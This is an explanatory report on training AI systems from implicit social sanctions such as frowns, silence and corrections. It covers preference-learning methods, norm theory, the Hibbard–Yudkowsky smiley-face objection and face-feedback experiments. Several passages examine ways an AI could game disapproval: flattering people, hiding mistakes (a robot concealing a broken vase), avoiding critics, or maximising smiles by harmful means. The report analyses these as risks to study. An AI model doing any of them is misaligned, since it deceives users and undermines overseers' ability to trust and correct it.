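# Training AI systems on implicit social sanctions: frowns, silence, withdrawal and correction

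## What is an implicit social sanction, and how can it train an AI system?

An implicit social sanction is an unprompted sign of displeasure, such as a frown, a curt reply, a correction or an early exit. Developers can train an AI system by using these reactions as evidence of how it ought to behave. Developers who train on human feedback mostly ask for it, by having someone pick the better of two answers or by providing a thumbs-down button, but people also react without being asked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of two collections of real chatbot conversations, found feedback in more than half of what users wrote in the later turns of long conversations. The study's attempts to improve a model with that feedback had mixed results.

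Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to cut her cover letter to one page. The reply fits on the page but leaves out the paragraph about her hospital work. She frowns at the screen and types the request again, adding that the hospital paragraph has to stay. The second version keeps the paragraph but drops the dates of her last two jobs, and she closes the window. She doesn't press the thumbs-down button under either reply. The company running the chatbot now has her two messages and the time the session ended, plus a few seconds of video of her face if her camera was on. Researchers in this area want to know how much a system can learn from signals like these.

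### What counts as a sanction

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a social sanction as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. This includes praise, though the relevant work on training AI systems is mostly about disapproval. Sanctions range from the loss of a job to a honk of the horn. Psychologists often prefer a narrower definition. The review *Social sanctions in response to injunctive norm violations* (Douglas, Holley and colleagues, 2024) counts only reactions intended to dissuade someone from breaking a norm. By that definition, the nurse's second message might be a sanction, but her frown would not. The broader definition suits machine learning better, because a recording shows what a reaction conveys but rarely what the person hoped to achieve.

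Implicit feedback is a reaction that people give during an interaction without being asked for an evaluation. An explicit rating is a deliberate evaluation, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reserves "implicit" for signals that people do not intend as explicit communication, which would exclude the nurse's second message. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes natural language, because a system needs a statistical model to turn words into a value, whereas it can use a button press directly. The broader definition is more convenient here, so "No, that's not what I meant" counts as implicit feedback even though people say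 it consciously.

Plenty of implicit feedback is not a sanction. Clicks, eye movements and the brain's electrical response to an error can all help a system estimate how well it is doing, but people do not address them to anyone. They also lack a shared meaning. Leibo and colleagues stress that convention makes an action a sign of disapproval, and no community has a convention about where the eyes should rest on a web page. A frown at a laptop in an empty room is a borderline case, since nobody is there to receive it, and Metz and colleagues class facial expressions as feedback without intent. This report counts it as a sanction because anyone who did see it could read it as disapproval. Closing a window is harder to classify. It can resemble walking away from a friend in mid-conversation, which is a snub, but people also close windows when they have what they came for.

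People routinely sanction each other in small ways, and these sanctions take two recurrent forms. Rossi, Zinken and colleagues reviewed video of families and friends in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom at breakfast, over board games and in cars. They marked every instance in which someone communicated disapproval to prompt a correction, an apology or a show of contrition. Sanctions that the researchers call "moralizing" mainly condemn, through criticism or ridicule. They often come too late to fix the problem, and people respond with contrition, defence or resistance. Directive sanctions aim to fix the problem and tend to lead to an immediate correction.

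*A coding scheme for (dis)approval-relevant events involving the direct social sanctioning* (Küttner, Kornfeld and Zinken, 2023) gives an example of the directive kind from a German game of Catan. Gabriel draws a card, announces that it lets him build two roads for free and reaches for the pieces. Gerald tells him to hold on, because he can't play that card until the next round. Gabriel puts the piece back with an "oh I see". The exchange is very low-key, but Gerald's interruption turns Gabriel's move into a mistake after the fact, and its timing and wording leave little doubt about which move he means.

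Directive sanctions are much more useful for training a model. The system can learn what to change from "Keep the hospital paragraph", but only that something went wrong from "this is useless". It is unclear how far this distinction carries over from breakfast-table conversation to chatbots, since there is little point in making software express remorse.

### How feedback changes a model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which a system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that grades the action. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible replies. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.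 Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a good cover letter, so developers estimate one from people's judgements.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first need a language model that can follow users' questions. Next they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find a response. Finally the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour the kinds of replies that score well. This is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and training on tasks with checkable answers, and says it mainly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which are roughly the kinds of things people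 frown about.

The usual raw material is a preference pair: a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The reward model learns scores $r$ that make people's choices probable under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to". If two replies have equal scores, each is preferred half the time; a reply that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that training a model only to maximize the score can make it lose the ability to write grammatically. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

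Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ controls how closely training ties the first to the second. Each fraction measures how much more probable a reply has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains ground on the rejected one.

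The nurse supplied no such pair. She frowned at one reply, and it had no rival. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) for unpaired data, where each example is a single reply with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\lambda_w (1 - v(x,y_w))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y_l}\big[\lambda_l\, v(x,y_l)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

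The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are now good and bad replies, which may answer different prompts. The value $v$ approaches 1 as a reply becomes much more probable than it was at the start, relative to $z_{\text{ref}}$, a running baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. Training pushes $v$ up for good replies and down for bad ones, and pushes less hard once a reply is far from the baseline. The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much each group counts. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains. But both weights equal 1 in the guide's default setting, so a thumbs-down counts for more than a thumbs-up only if the trainer sets the weights that way.

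In the 2024 experiments, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good replies, which helps when the data is mainly complaints. But those models are now small and old, and the experiments relied heavily on preference pairs split in two. Labels from such deliberate comparisons are much cleaner than labels from frowns. For unsolicited reactions, the mixed results of the 2025 dialogue study are the better guide. KTO doesn't need pairs, but someone still has to decide that a given reaction means "undesirable".

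### From a fault to a recorded reaction

When an AI system commits a fault, the fault becomes a usable label only if the person notices it, minds it and shows that they mind, and the system then detects the reaction and attributes it to the right behaviour.

Sometimes a person reacts when the system has done nothing wrong. The nurse may be frowning because of a headache or a message from her landlord. Cui and colleagues note that a person's surroundings usually contain more than the machine and its task. They add that even a clear expression can have several meanings, since a smile may signal satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

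Whether a person notices a mistake depends on what they know and can perceive. The nurse caught the missing dates because she knows her own career. If the chatbot had misstated a licensing rule, she might have missed the error and thanked it. Metz and colleagues describe a robot's owner who admits to poor eyesight and trouble telling small objects apart. That owner's calm is weak evidence that the robot has put small objects in the right place.

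People may also notice a fault and not mind. In a theory paper described by AICE, a research centre at the University of Amsterdam, Gerben van Kleef and colleagues challenge the assumption that people always disapprove of norm violations. Onlookers may oppose the violator, go along with the violation or actively support it.

People who mind a behavior may not show it. Douglas and colleagues note that the target of a sanction may retaliate and that bystanders may think worse of someone who seems aggressive. People who want to avoid conflict hold back, and people in general overestimate how readily they would speak up. A chatbot cannot snub a user later, so users may be franker with it than with a colleague. The review gives this guess some support, since people sanction more on social media, where they see few drawbacks to doing so. But a user who expects no improvement has little reason to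 complain.

Whether an AI system can detect an implicit sanction depends partly on its equipment. A text-only chatbot cannot see faces. A system with a camera can, but many spontaneous expressions last less than half a second, and Cui and colleagues warn that computer-vision systems trained on acted or exaggerated faces can miss them. Even a trained observer can miss a sanction when the conventions behind it are unfamiliar. Leibo and colleagues retell how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, misunderstood their repeated warnings against public displays of emotion until they resorted to stronger sanctions.

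The last step is credit assignment, working out which part of the behaviour a reaction was about. Reactions lag behind events by varying amounts, and some come early, when a person sees trouble ahead. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes the same difficulty with button presses, where a fast-moving agent has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses. Common remedies assume a fixed delay or spread the credit over recent actions according to a probability distribution. The lag matters less in a chat, but one message may react to a thirty-sentence reply in which only one sentence was wrong. Metz and colleagues write the whole translation as a function $\phi: m \to (\mathcal{T}, r_{fb})$, which takes a raw measurement $m$ and returns a target $\mathcal{T}$, the behaviour in question, and a feedback value $r_{fb}$.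 A sentiment classifier that scores a message as −1, 0 or +1 supplies the feedback value but does not identify the target.

If each of the five steps after the fault succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of faults would end up as correct records. The missing faults would not be random either. Douglas and colleagues report that outgoing people who feel accepted by their peers are more likely to speak up, so their standards would weigh more in the data. This is selection bias, the error that arises because those who react differ from those who do not.

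### Reactions as evidence about an unknown reward

A cautious system would treat a reaction as evidence about what the person wants, to be weighed against other evidence, and not as the reward itself. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general way of doing this. They model whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, which often nobody has spelled out, and assume that people tend to choose what serves their wishes:

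$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The reaction the system observed is $c^*$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of everything the person could have done instead, including nothing. The reward function $r$ gives a number to each possible course of behaviour by the machine. It depends on what the person wants, and the system does not know it. Since $r$ applies only to machine behaviour, a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option $c$, such as a button press or a sentence, into the behaviour it stands for. If an option fits many behaviours, the full version of the formula averages over them. The coefficient $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values they nearly always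 pick the best option. The denominator sums over all the options so that their probabilities add up to one. Because of the exponential, each extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds by the same factor.

The system then works backwards with Bayes' rule. Its belief in a candidate reward function after the reaction is proportional to its belief beforehand times the probability of that reaction under the candidate:

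$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)$$

Jeon and colleagues treat a robot's off switch as a choice between two behaviors. If the owner presses it, the robot's behavior is whatever it had done up to that moment followed by standing still, and if the owner does nothing, it is the planned path. Suppose the path crosses a rug, and the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner minds, making crossing worth −2, or likes the shortcut, making it worth +1. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who minds presses the switch with probability 0.88, and an owner who doesn't presses it with probability 0.27. A press therefore raises the robot's belief that the owner minds from 50% to 77%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the owner chooses almost at random, and a press raises the belief only to 54%.

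The same arithmetic lets the robot treat silence as evidence. If the owner does nothing and $\beta = 1$, the robot's belief that the owner minds drops to 14%. That strong conclusion assumes the owner was watching. If owners look up only one time in five and do nothing otherwise, the correct figure is 47%, and the robot has learned almost nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on the observation model, which is the assumption about how likely a reaction is, given the behaviour, the person and the situation. Cui and colleagues' model allows for any human or environmental factor that affects the reaction, and they propose to learn from recordings what reactions indicate instead of presuming that people choose them rationally.

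Treating reactions as choices also corrects some naive readings of them. Studies that Jeon and colleagues cite show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so punishment should count as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. The nurse who frowned at the letter might have been pleased with it if a worse chatbot had written it. Instructions work similarly. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The type of reaction is also informative. The nurse rephrased after the first reply but left after the second, which suggests that she no longer thought another attempt was worth her time.

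To combine several reactions, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, assuming that the reactions are independent given the reward. That assumption is doubtful in a case like the nurse's. If she was tired, her tiredness may have caused the frown, the curt second message and the early exit, and multiplying would then treat its effects as three separate complaints about the letter.

The bigger worry is that the model may not fit at all. People don't choose a frown from a set of options, and the set the model assumes is usually a guess. Jeon and colleagues say only that their formalism covers many types of feedback, not all. They also warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have specified by hand.

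The table sets out the main signals, with two kinds of feedback that are not implicit sanctions for comparison.

| Signal | What the system observes | Cost to the person | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frown or other facial expression | Movements of the face and head on video | None, apart from being on camera | It may concern something else, or mean concentration |
| Silence or a short reply | A gap, or fewer words than usual | None; it saves effort | Contentment, inattention, hurry and annoyance look alike |
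| Leaving | The end of the session | Any help still to come | The person may have finished or given up |
| Rephrasing | A new message close in meaning to the last one | Time and typing | The reply may have been bad, or the first request unclear |
| Correction (directive) | Words that state what to change | Time, and knowing what is wrong | It may hold for this case only or as a general rule |
| Complaint (condemning) | Criticism or ridicule | Effort and, among people, the risk of retaliation | It leaves open what the system should have done |
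| Switching a robot off | A button press at a given moment | An unfinished task | The trouble may lie in the last action or in the whole plan |
| Clicks, gaze, brain signals (implicit, not sanctions) | Logs, eye tracking, electrical activity | None for clicks; sensors for the rest | Attention is not approval |
| Thumbs-down or low score (explicit rating) | A value attached to one reply | A click and a moment's thought | The reason is missing, and only some people bother |

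## Why would disapproval teach an AI system what people value?

The case for learning from disapproval rests on how people learn to behave around one another. It has four premises:

1. People follow many norms that nobody can state precisely as rules.
2. They uphold these norms by showing approval and disapproval, often in small ways.
3. Newcomers to a community, including children, learn the norms largely from those signs.
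4. An AI system can detect the same signs and adjust its behaviour to them.

If all four are true, a system could learn norms that no developer knows how to write into its instructions. It still wouldn't have learned what people value, because people value many things that nobody polices, such as a good night's sleep, and disapprove of some things that do no harm.

### Unwritten norms

Leibo and colleagues set out a detailed theory of how norms depend on disapproval in 2024, and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They define a behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it because of precedent, and generic if it holds among strangers across a whole society. Not littering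 in a park is a norm in this sense, because people who have never met disapprove of litter in much the same way. One of the researchers grew up in a family that expected everyone to wash their hands on coming home. That rule has the same structure, but it doesn't count as a norm because it applies only within one family.

An implicit norm is one that a community cannot put into standard wording. "Implicit" here describes the norm, so explicit feedback such as a rating can still enforce an implicit norm. One example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. In a 1982 study that Leibo and colleagues cite, Japanese people sat farther apart while talking than Venezuelans did, with Americans in between. Yet people from the same community give different answers when asked what the right distance is. Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, do have standard wording, and they can conflict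 with implicit ones. On a road with a 65 mph sign, other drivers may honk at anyone who goes slower than 75. A self-driving car that knew only the sign would stay within the legal limit and annoy the drivers behind it.

It is debatable how much of this a modern system still has to learn from reactions. Researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already knows the difference from its training text. Text is less helpful with norms that are local or new. A comedy-writing assistant and a kindergarten teacher's assistant need different manners, and norms sometimes change quickly. A chatbot also tends to know much less than the user about its situation, including who the user is and why they are asking. Reactions from the people involved could fill some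 of those gaps.

Leibo and colleagues cite studies in which children of two or three react negatively to people who break norms, and children of six may give something up to punish selfishness. This suggests that children grasp early on that norms exist and that people enforce them. But they may not have learned the norms from disapproval, since they also copy adults and listen to explanations. Children also want company and approval from the start, whereas a machine has no such desire unless its designers give it one.

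### Sanctions as information

In this theory, people act by completing a pattern. They answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" in roughly the way a language model continues a text. Disapproval works by changing the material from which they complete the pattern. Leibo and colleagues call an actor sensitive to a sanction if

$$p(a \mid z(o, m')) < p(a \mid z(o, m))$$

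Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is what the actor observes and $m$ is the actor's memory. The altered memory $m'$ is $m$ plus a record of someone meeting with disapproval for doing something like $a$. The symbol $z$ stands for what the actor has in mind after combining the observation with relevant memories, and $p$ is the network that turns this into a probability for each action. The inequality means that remembering the sanction makes the action less likely. Suppose a chatbot on a film forum has a record of a moderator telling someone off for revealing an ending. If the chatbot is sensitive to sanctions, it becomes less likely to reveal endings itself, although nobody has told it off.

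In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward acts on the agent that receives it, and a designer decides in advance what counts as reward. A social sanction can influence anyone who sees it or hears about it, and convention determines what counts as one. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved appallingly, you haven't punished the prime minister, but you may have changed your friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave. On this view, an AI system could learn from how people sanction one another, which would give it far more examples than reactions to the system itself. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to any population pick up its norms this way.

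The 2026 paper also compares the two kinds of norm to two ways of changing a language model. An explicit norm is like an instruction in the model's prompt, which takes effect immediately and lasts only while it is there. An implicit norm is like a change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and takes many repetitions to form. A single complaint can therefore guide the rest of a conversation, but giving the model a lasting habit would take many complaints and further training.

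Leibo and colleagues describe sanctioning as a universal interface through which people could tell machines what is appropriate. They reject a "sanction now" button for users as inflexible. They would prefer software that detects sanctions in what people write, combines them with other signs, such as the user ending the conversation, and passes the result to reinforcement learning as a reward. This fits poorly with their own theory. A single number leaves out who disapproved, of what, and of whom in which role, which is most of what the theory says an observer learns from a sanction. It also gives the system something to maximise. Their safeguards address a different danger, that hostile users might deliberately teach the system bad behaviour. They would check whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the norm, and would hold back a newly learned norm until it had passed stress tests.

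What disapproval teaches an AI system also depends on what people disapprove of. Leibo and colleagues describe a study of the Turkana, a herding people in northwest Kenya, in which participants heard stories about warriors who had let down a raiding party. The participants were significantly more willing to punish a coward than an unskilled warrior. Most of a chatbot's faults look more like lack of skill. The nurse who frowned at her cover letter was disappointed by poor work, and she probably didn't think the chatbot had wronged her. Training on reactions like hers would mostly teach a system to do its tasks better, which is useful but quite different from learning right and wrong.

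### Minimising expected disapproval

Janhonen (2023), in *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, proposes making the avoidance of disapproval part of an AI system's goals. The system would learn to recognise disapproval in faces, voices and posture and to link each instance to an action and a situation. Over time, it would build a map of what people mind. Before acting, it would check each step of its plan against the map and favour the steps likely to cause the least disapproval. The proposal is mainly for robots and other systems with a visible presence among people, since software that only processes data needs little social sensitivity.

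Janhonen argues that understanding people is not enough, because someone who understands others without caring about them can exploit them. Disapproval therefore has to affect what the system tries to do. But a system that yields to pressure from whoever is present would be dangerous too. Janhonen's example is a television experiment in which the mentalist Derren Brown put people under social pressure to commit a staged murder. Janhonen argues that the subjects would surely have stopped if they had known how many viewers were watching.

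The main safeguard is therefore an "invisible audience". The system would estimate how the wider society would react to an action, even when nobody was around, and this estimate would outweigh pressure from a single user. A robot strong enough to flip a car can't safely learn manners by trial and error, as children can because they are relatively harmless. Janhonen would therefore give such a robot fixed prohibitions from the start, for example against killing, and suggests that some of its early learning could take place in simulation. When social signals conflict and the choice needs careful thought, the system would at first refer it to a human. Fishing for praise and silencing critics would count as violations.

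This is a philosophical proposal, and Janhonen reports no experiment. It depends heavily on how well the system can predict the reactions of an invisible audience, people who aren't there. Predictions that were too harsh would make the system timid or officious, and predictions that were too lenient would offer no protection.

### What simulations and language models show

Some researchers have studied learning from sanctions in simulated societies. Köster and colleagues (2022) modelled how agents learn to enforce and obey taboos. Their results support the value of "spurious normativity", their term for rules that have no material consequences of their own. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on records of sanctions to represent an agent's judgement of what is normative. Leibo and colleagues cite that work as an example of a bandwagon effect, in which sanctioning spreads through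 a group.

These simulations suggest that agents can learn norms from sanctions, but that the norms need not be sensible. An agent that learns from disapproval alone has no obvious way to tell an arbitrary taboo from a rule that prevents harm. Leibo and colleagues also caution that in models of this type, including these two, the modeller has to assign a number to every payoff and to the effect of every sanction, and small changes in how those numbers rank can change the result dramatically. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about what a real system would learn from people's frowns.

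In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on whether language models can predict human disapproval. They built a dataset called NormReact from 450 everyday situations, such as someone wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 people in the United States how family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would and should react to each one. The options ranged from doing nothing, through gossip and confrontation, to praise. Six language models answered the same questions.

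The people predicted that close friends and family would do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. Some of this inaction is tolerance, since raters found only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate. But the people also expected strangers to feel anger, contempt and disgust more often (65%) than close friends and family (47%), even though they expected strangers to react less often.

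The models predicted more gossip and verbal confrontation than people expected. Their predictions of behaviour were worst for strangers, although the stronger models shifted towards "do nothing" there. When asked what observers should do, the models favoured gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain too much outrage and too few everyday examples of people letting things go. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in the study, so the size of the gap may have changed. The study compared the models with people's expectations rather than their actual behaviour. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If so, the models' predictions are even further from actual behaviour than the comparison suggests.

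An error of this kind would distort what a system learns from silence. Suppose a robot does something in front of a stranger, starts with a 50% estimate that it was a violation, and assumes that strangers never object to acceptable behaviour. The stranger says nothing. If 60% of strangers stay silent after a violation, the robot should lower its estimate to 38%. If it wrongly assumes that only 20% would stay silent, it will lower its estimate to 17%. A system that overestimates how harshly people react will therefore be too quick to treat silence as approval. It is an open question whether people treat a chatbot as a stranger, a friend or neither. Gossip is also hard to learn from, because a user's complaints to friends don't appear in the conversation with the chatbot.

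Systems that rely on cameras may have further trouble. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models that accept text and images on stories about norms such as queueing and giving up a seat to an elderly person. In some versions, bystanders praised or sanctioned the main character. The models reasoned about the norms better from text than from images. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so this gap may also have narrowed.

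### Smiling faces

The best-known objection to rewarding machines for human reactions was made against a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then have this recognition hard-wired as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In a 2006 draft book chapter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The objection is that a recogniser trained on happy people will also respond to other things, and a powerful enough system would look for whatever triggers it most easily.

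*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. In a June 2006 message, Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person does and would not be fooled by a molecular smiley face. He added that he had moved on from hard-wired recognition anyway. In their mailing-list exchange, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general to this kind of training, and that one can always appeal to some unspecified algorithm that doesn't have it. Hibbard answered that examples of systems that fail trivially don't demonstrate a general problem.

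Hibbard's point about recognition has held up well, since current models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a smiling person. But accurate recognition would not be enough. A drug that kept people smiling would produce real smiles, and a flawless recogniser would reward the machine for administering it. Hibbard saw part of this problem. His slide *What is This Thing Called Love?* has the machine predict people's future happiness and quality of life. It also rules out using a single average for everyone, so that the machine gains nothing by killing unhappy people, and compares the ideal to a mother who values every child. In the 2006 discussions he went further and suggested treating the dead as maximally unhappy. These repairs close only the loopholes that someone has already thought of.

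The same difficulty arises with disapproval. A system that aims to see fewer frowns can succeed by doing better work, but also by flattering people, hiding its mistakes or avoiding critics. These tactics don't require superintelligence, and experiments on feedback gaming have looked for milder forms of them in ordinary language models.

### Bad norms and outward compliance

Even a system that learned from disapproval as intended would learn whatever its community enforces. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sanctioning can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. Janhonen worries that a system would absorb people's favouritism towards attractive people and members of their own group, and that those who express their feelings most dramatically might influence it most.

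The two proposals respond differently. Leibo and colleagues imagine many communities, each adapting a shared base model to its own norms, while the company behind the model stays responsible for basic safety, ethics and law. That would stop one group's norms from governing everyone, but it would also let an extremist network teach its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues see no single answer to when the company should step in. Janhonen hopes that a system which has mastered convention could later learn to criticise it, though by the account of moral development that Janhonen draws on, only a minority of people get that far. Disapproval can show which norms a community enforces, but both proposals rely on something else, either a company's rules or a capacity for moral reasoning, to judge whether the community should enforce them.

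A further worry is that a system might behave well without having internalised the norms. The difference shows when nobody is watching, or when the system finds an easier way to avoid disapproval, such as avoiding people altogether. Janhonen proposes that the system judge an act by how people would judge it, whatever reaction it expects to receive. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and hides the pieces. It has avoided a frown, but it still estimates that the owner would judge what it did as harshly as before, or more so. This is an improvement on counting frowns, but the estimate comes from a learned model, and a system trained to score well may find acts that the model wrongly rates as acceptable.

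Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests, more simply, that a norm is internalised once training has built it into the weights. Yet they also observe that a short prompt can make a language model act like a righteous person or a psychopath. Such a model has learned how a decent person behaves, but this does not ensure that it will behave that way.

### Harms that nobody frowns at

Some harms, such as Janhonen's example of insider trading, draw no disapproval because people don't understand them. Other harms draw disapproval too late. If a chatbot's financial advice turns out badly after ten years, the user won't be displeased until long after the conversation.

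In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard argues that a machine could deal with the delay between an action and its consequences by replaying events in an internal simulation, where the delay is short. It could then learn which action led to which result. This might work if the simulation were accurate, but the machine would then be relying on its own forecast of the harm, and an actual frown would add little.

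Leibo and colleagues offer part of a better reply, which is that norms can protect people from harms whose cause nobody has identified. Traditional rules about diet and hygiene, for instance, may have survived partly because they prevented disease, before anyone understood why. People who hold such a norm disapprove immediately of an action whose damage appears much later, so a system that learned the norm would avoid the damage without ever observing it. But such norms take time to form, and AI systems can cause harms that no community has a norm against yet. If a chatbot gave a million people the same slightly bad advice about their pensions, each person would see only one polite, plausible reply and have no reason to object.

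## Can an agent learn a task from people's faces?

Agents have learned a few simple tasks from people's faces, such as steering a toy taxi towards its passengers. The experiments were small, and several of them made faces easier to read than in ordinary life, for instance by asking people to be expressive. Much of this work builds on an earlier method in which people trained agents with a pair of buttons.

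### Training with buttons

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method called TAMER. A human trainer watches an agent play a game and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts how the trainer would respond if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It does not use the game's score, so the trainer can teach it any behaviour that the function can represent.

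Most reinforcement learning algorithms add up predicted rewards far into the future. A TAMER agent uses only the trainer's next predicted response, because the trainer should already have considered the consequences. Someone who watches a Tetris piece land badly can disapprove immediately, long before the gap it leaves ends the game.

Credit assignment was easy in Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second and the trainer could respond to each piece. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so Knox and Stone spread each press over several recent steps. If $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay, a step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

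$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit because it is too recent. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent compares the press with its prediction for this weighted mixture of steps and adjusts $\hat{H}$ to reduce the error.

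When the trainer presses nothing, the agent doesn't update, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. But a camera records some expression in every frame, so a system that learns from faces has to decide which expressions are reactions to the agent.

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. By the third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The automatic methods in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared five or fewer at that stage, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands after several thousand games. In Mountain Car, the results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers beat a well-tuned automatic learner throughout, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than it.

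People can therefore teach an agent a decent policy quickly, but they don't keep giving feedback. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar decline in a TAMER study with hundreds of people. A person's face might still provide feedback after they have tired of pressing keys.

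### Replacing the buttons with a face

The simplest way to train an agent on faces is to assign each expression a reward in advance. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues did this in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) with a small robot car in a physical maze. A classifier sorted the observer's expression into one of eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1.

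Their algorithm keeps two separate estimates and chooses the action

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\alpha_q\, \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\, \hat{H}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the long-term reward that the agent expects from the task itself, such as a point for reaching the exit, and $\hat{H}$ is TAMER's prediction of the person's response. The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks at every step, halving about every 7,000, so the person guides the agent's early exploration and the task's own reward gradually becomes the main influence.

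Arakawa and colleagues used a program instead of a human observer in their main tests, a maze game and a taxi game. Its feedback was often late, sometimes missing, and in some runs stopped after 30 episodes. The combined algorithm learned better than an agent that used only the task reward or only the feedback. Simply adding the feedback to the task reward helped when the feedback arrived on time, but a delay of a step or two removed the benefit.

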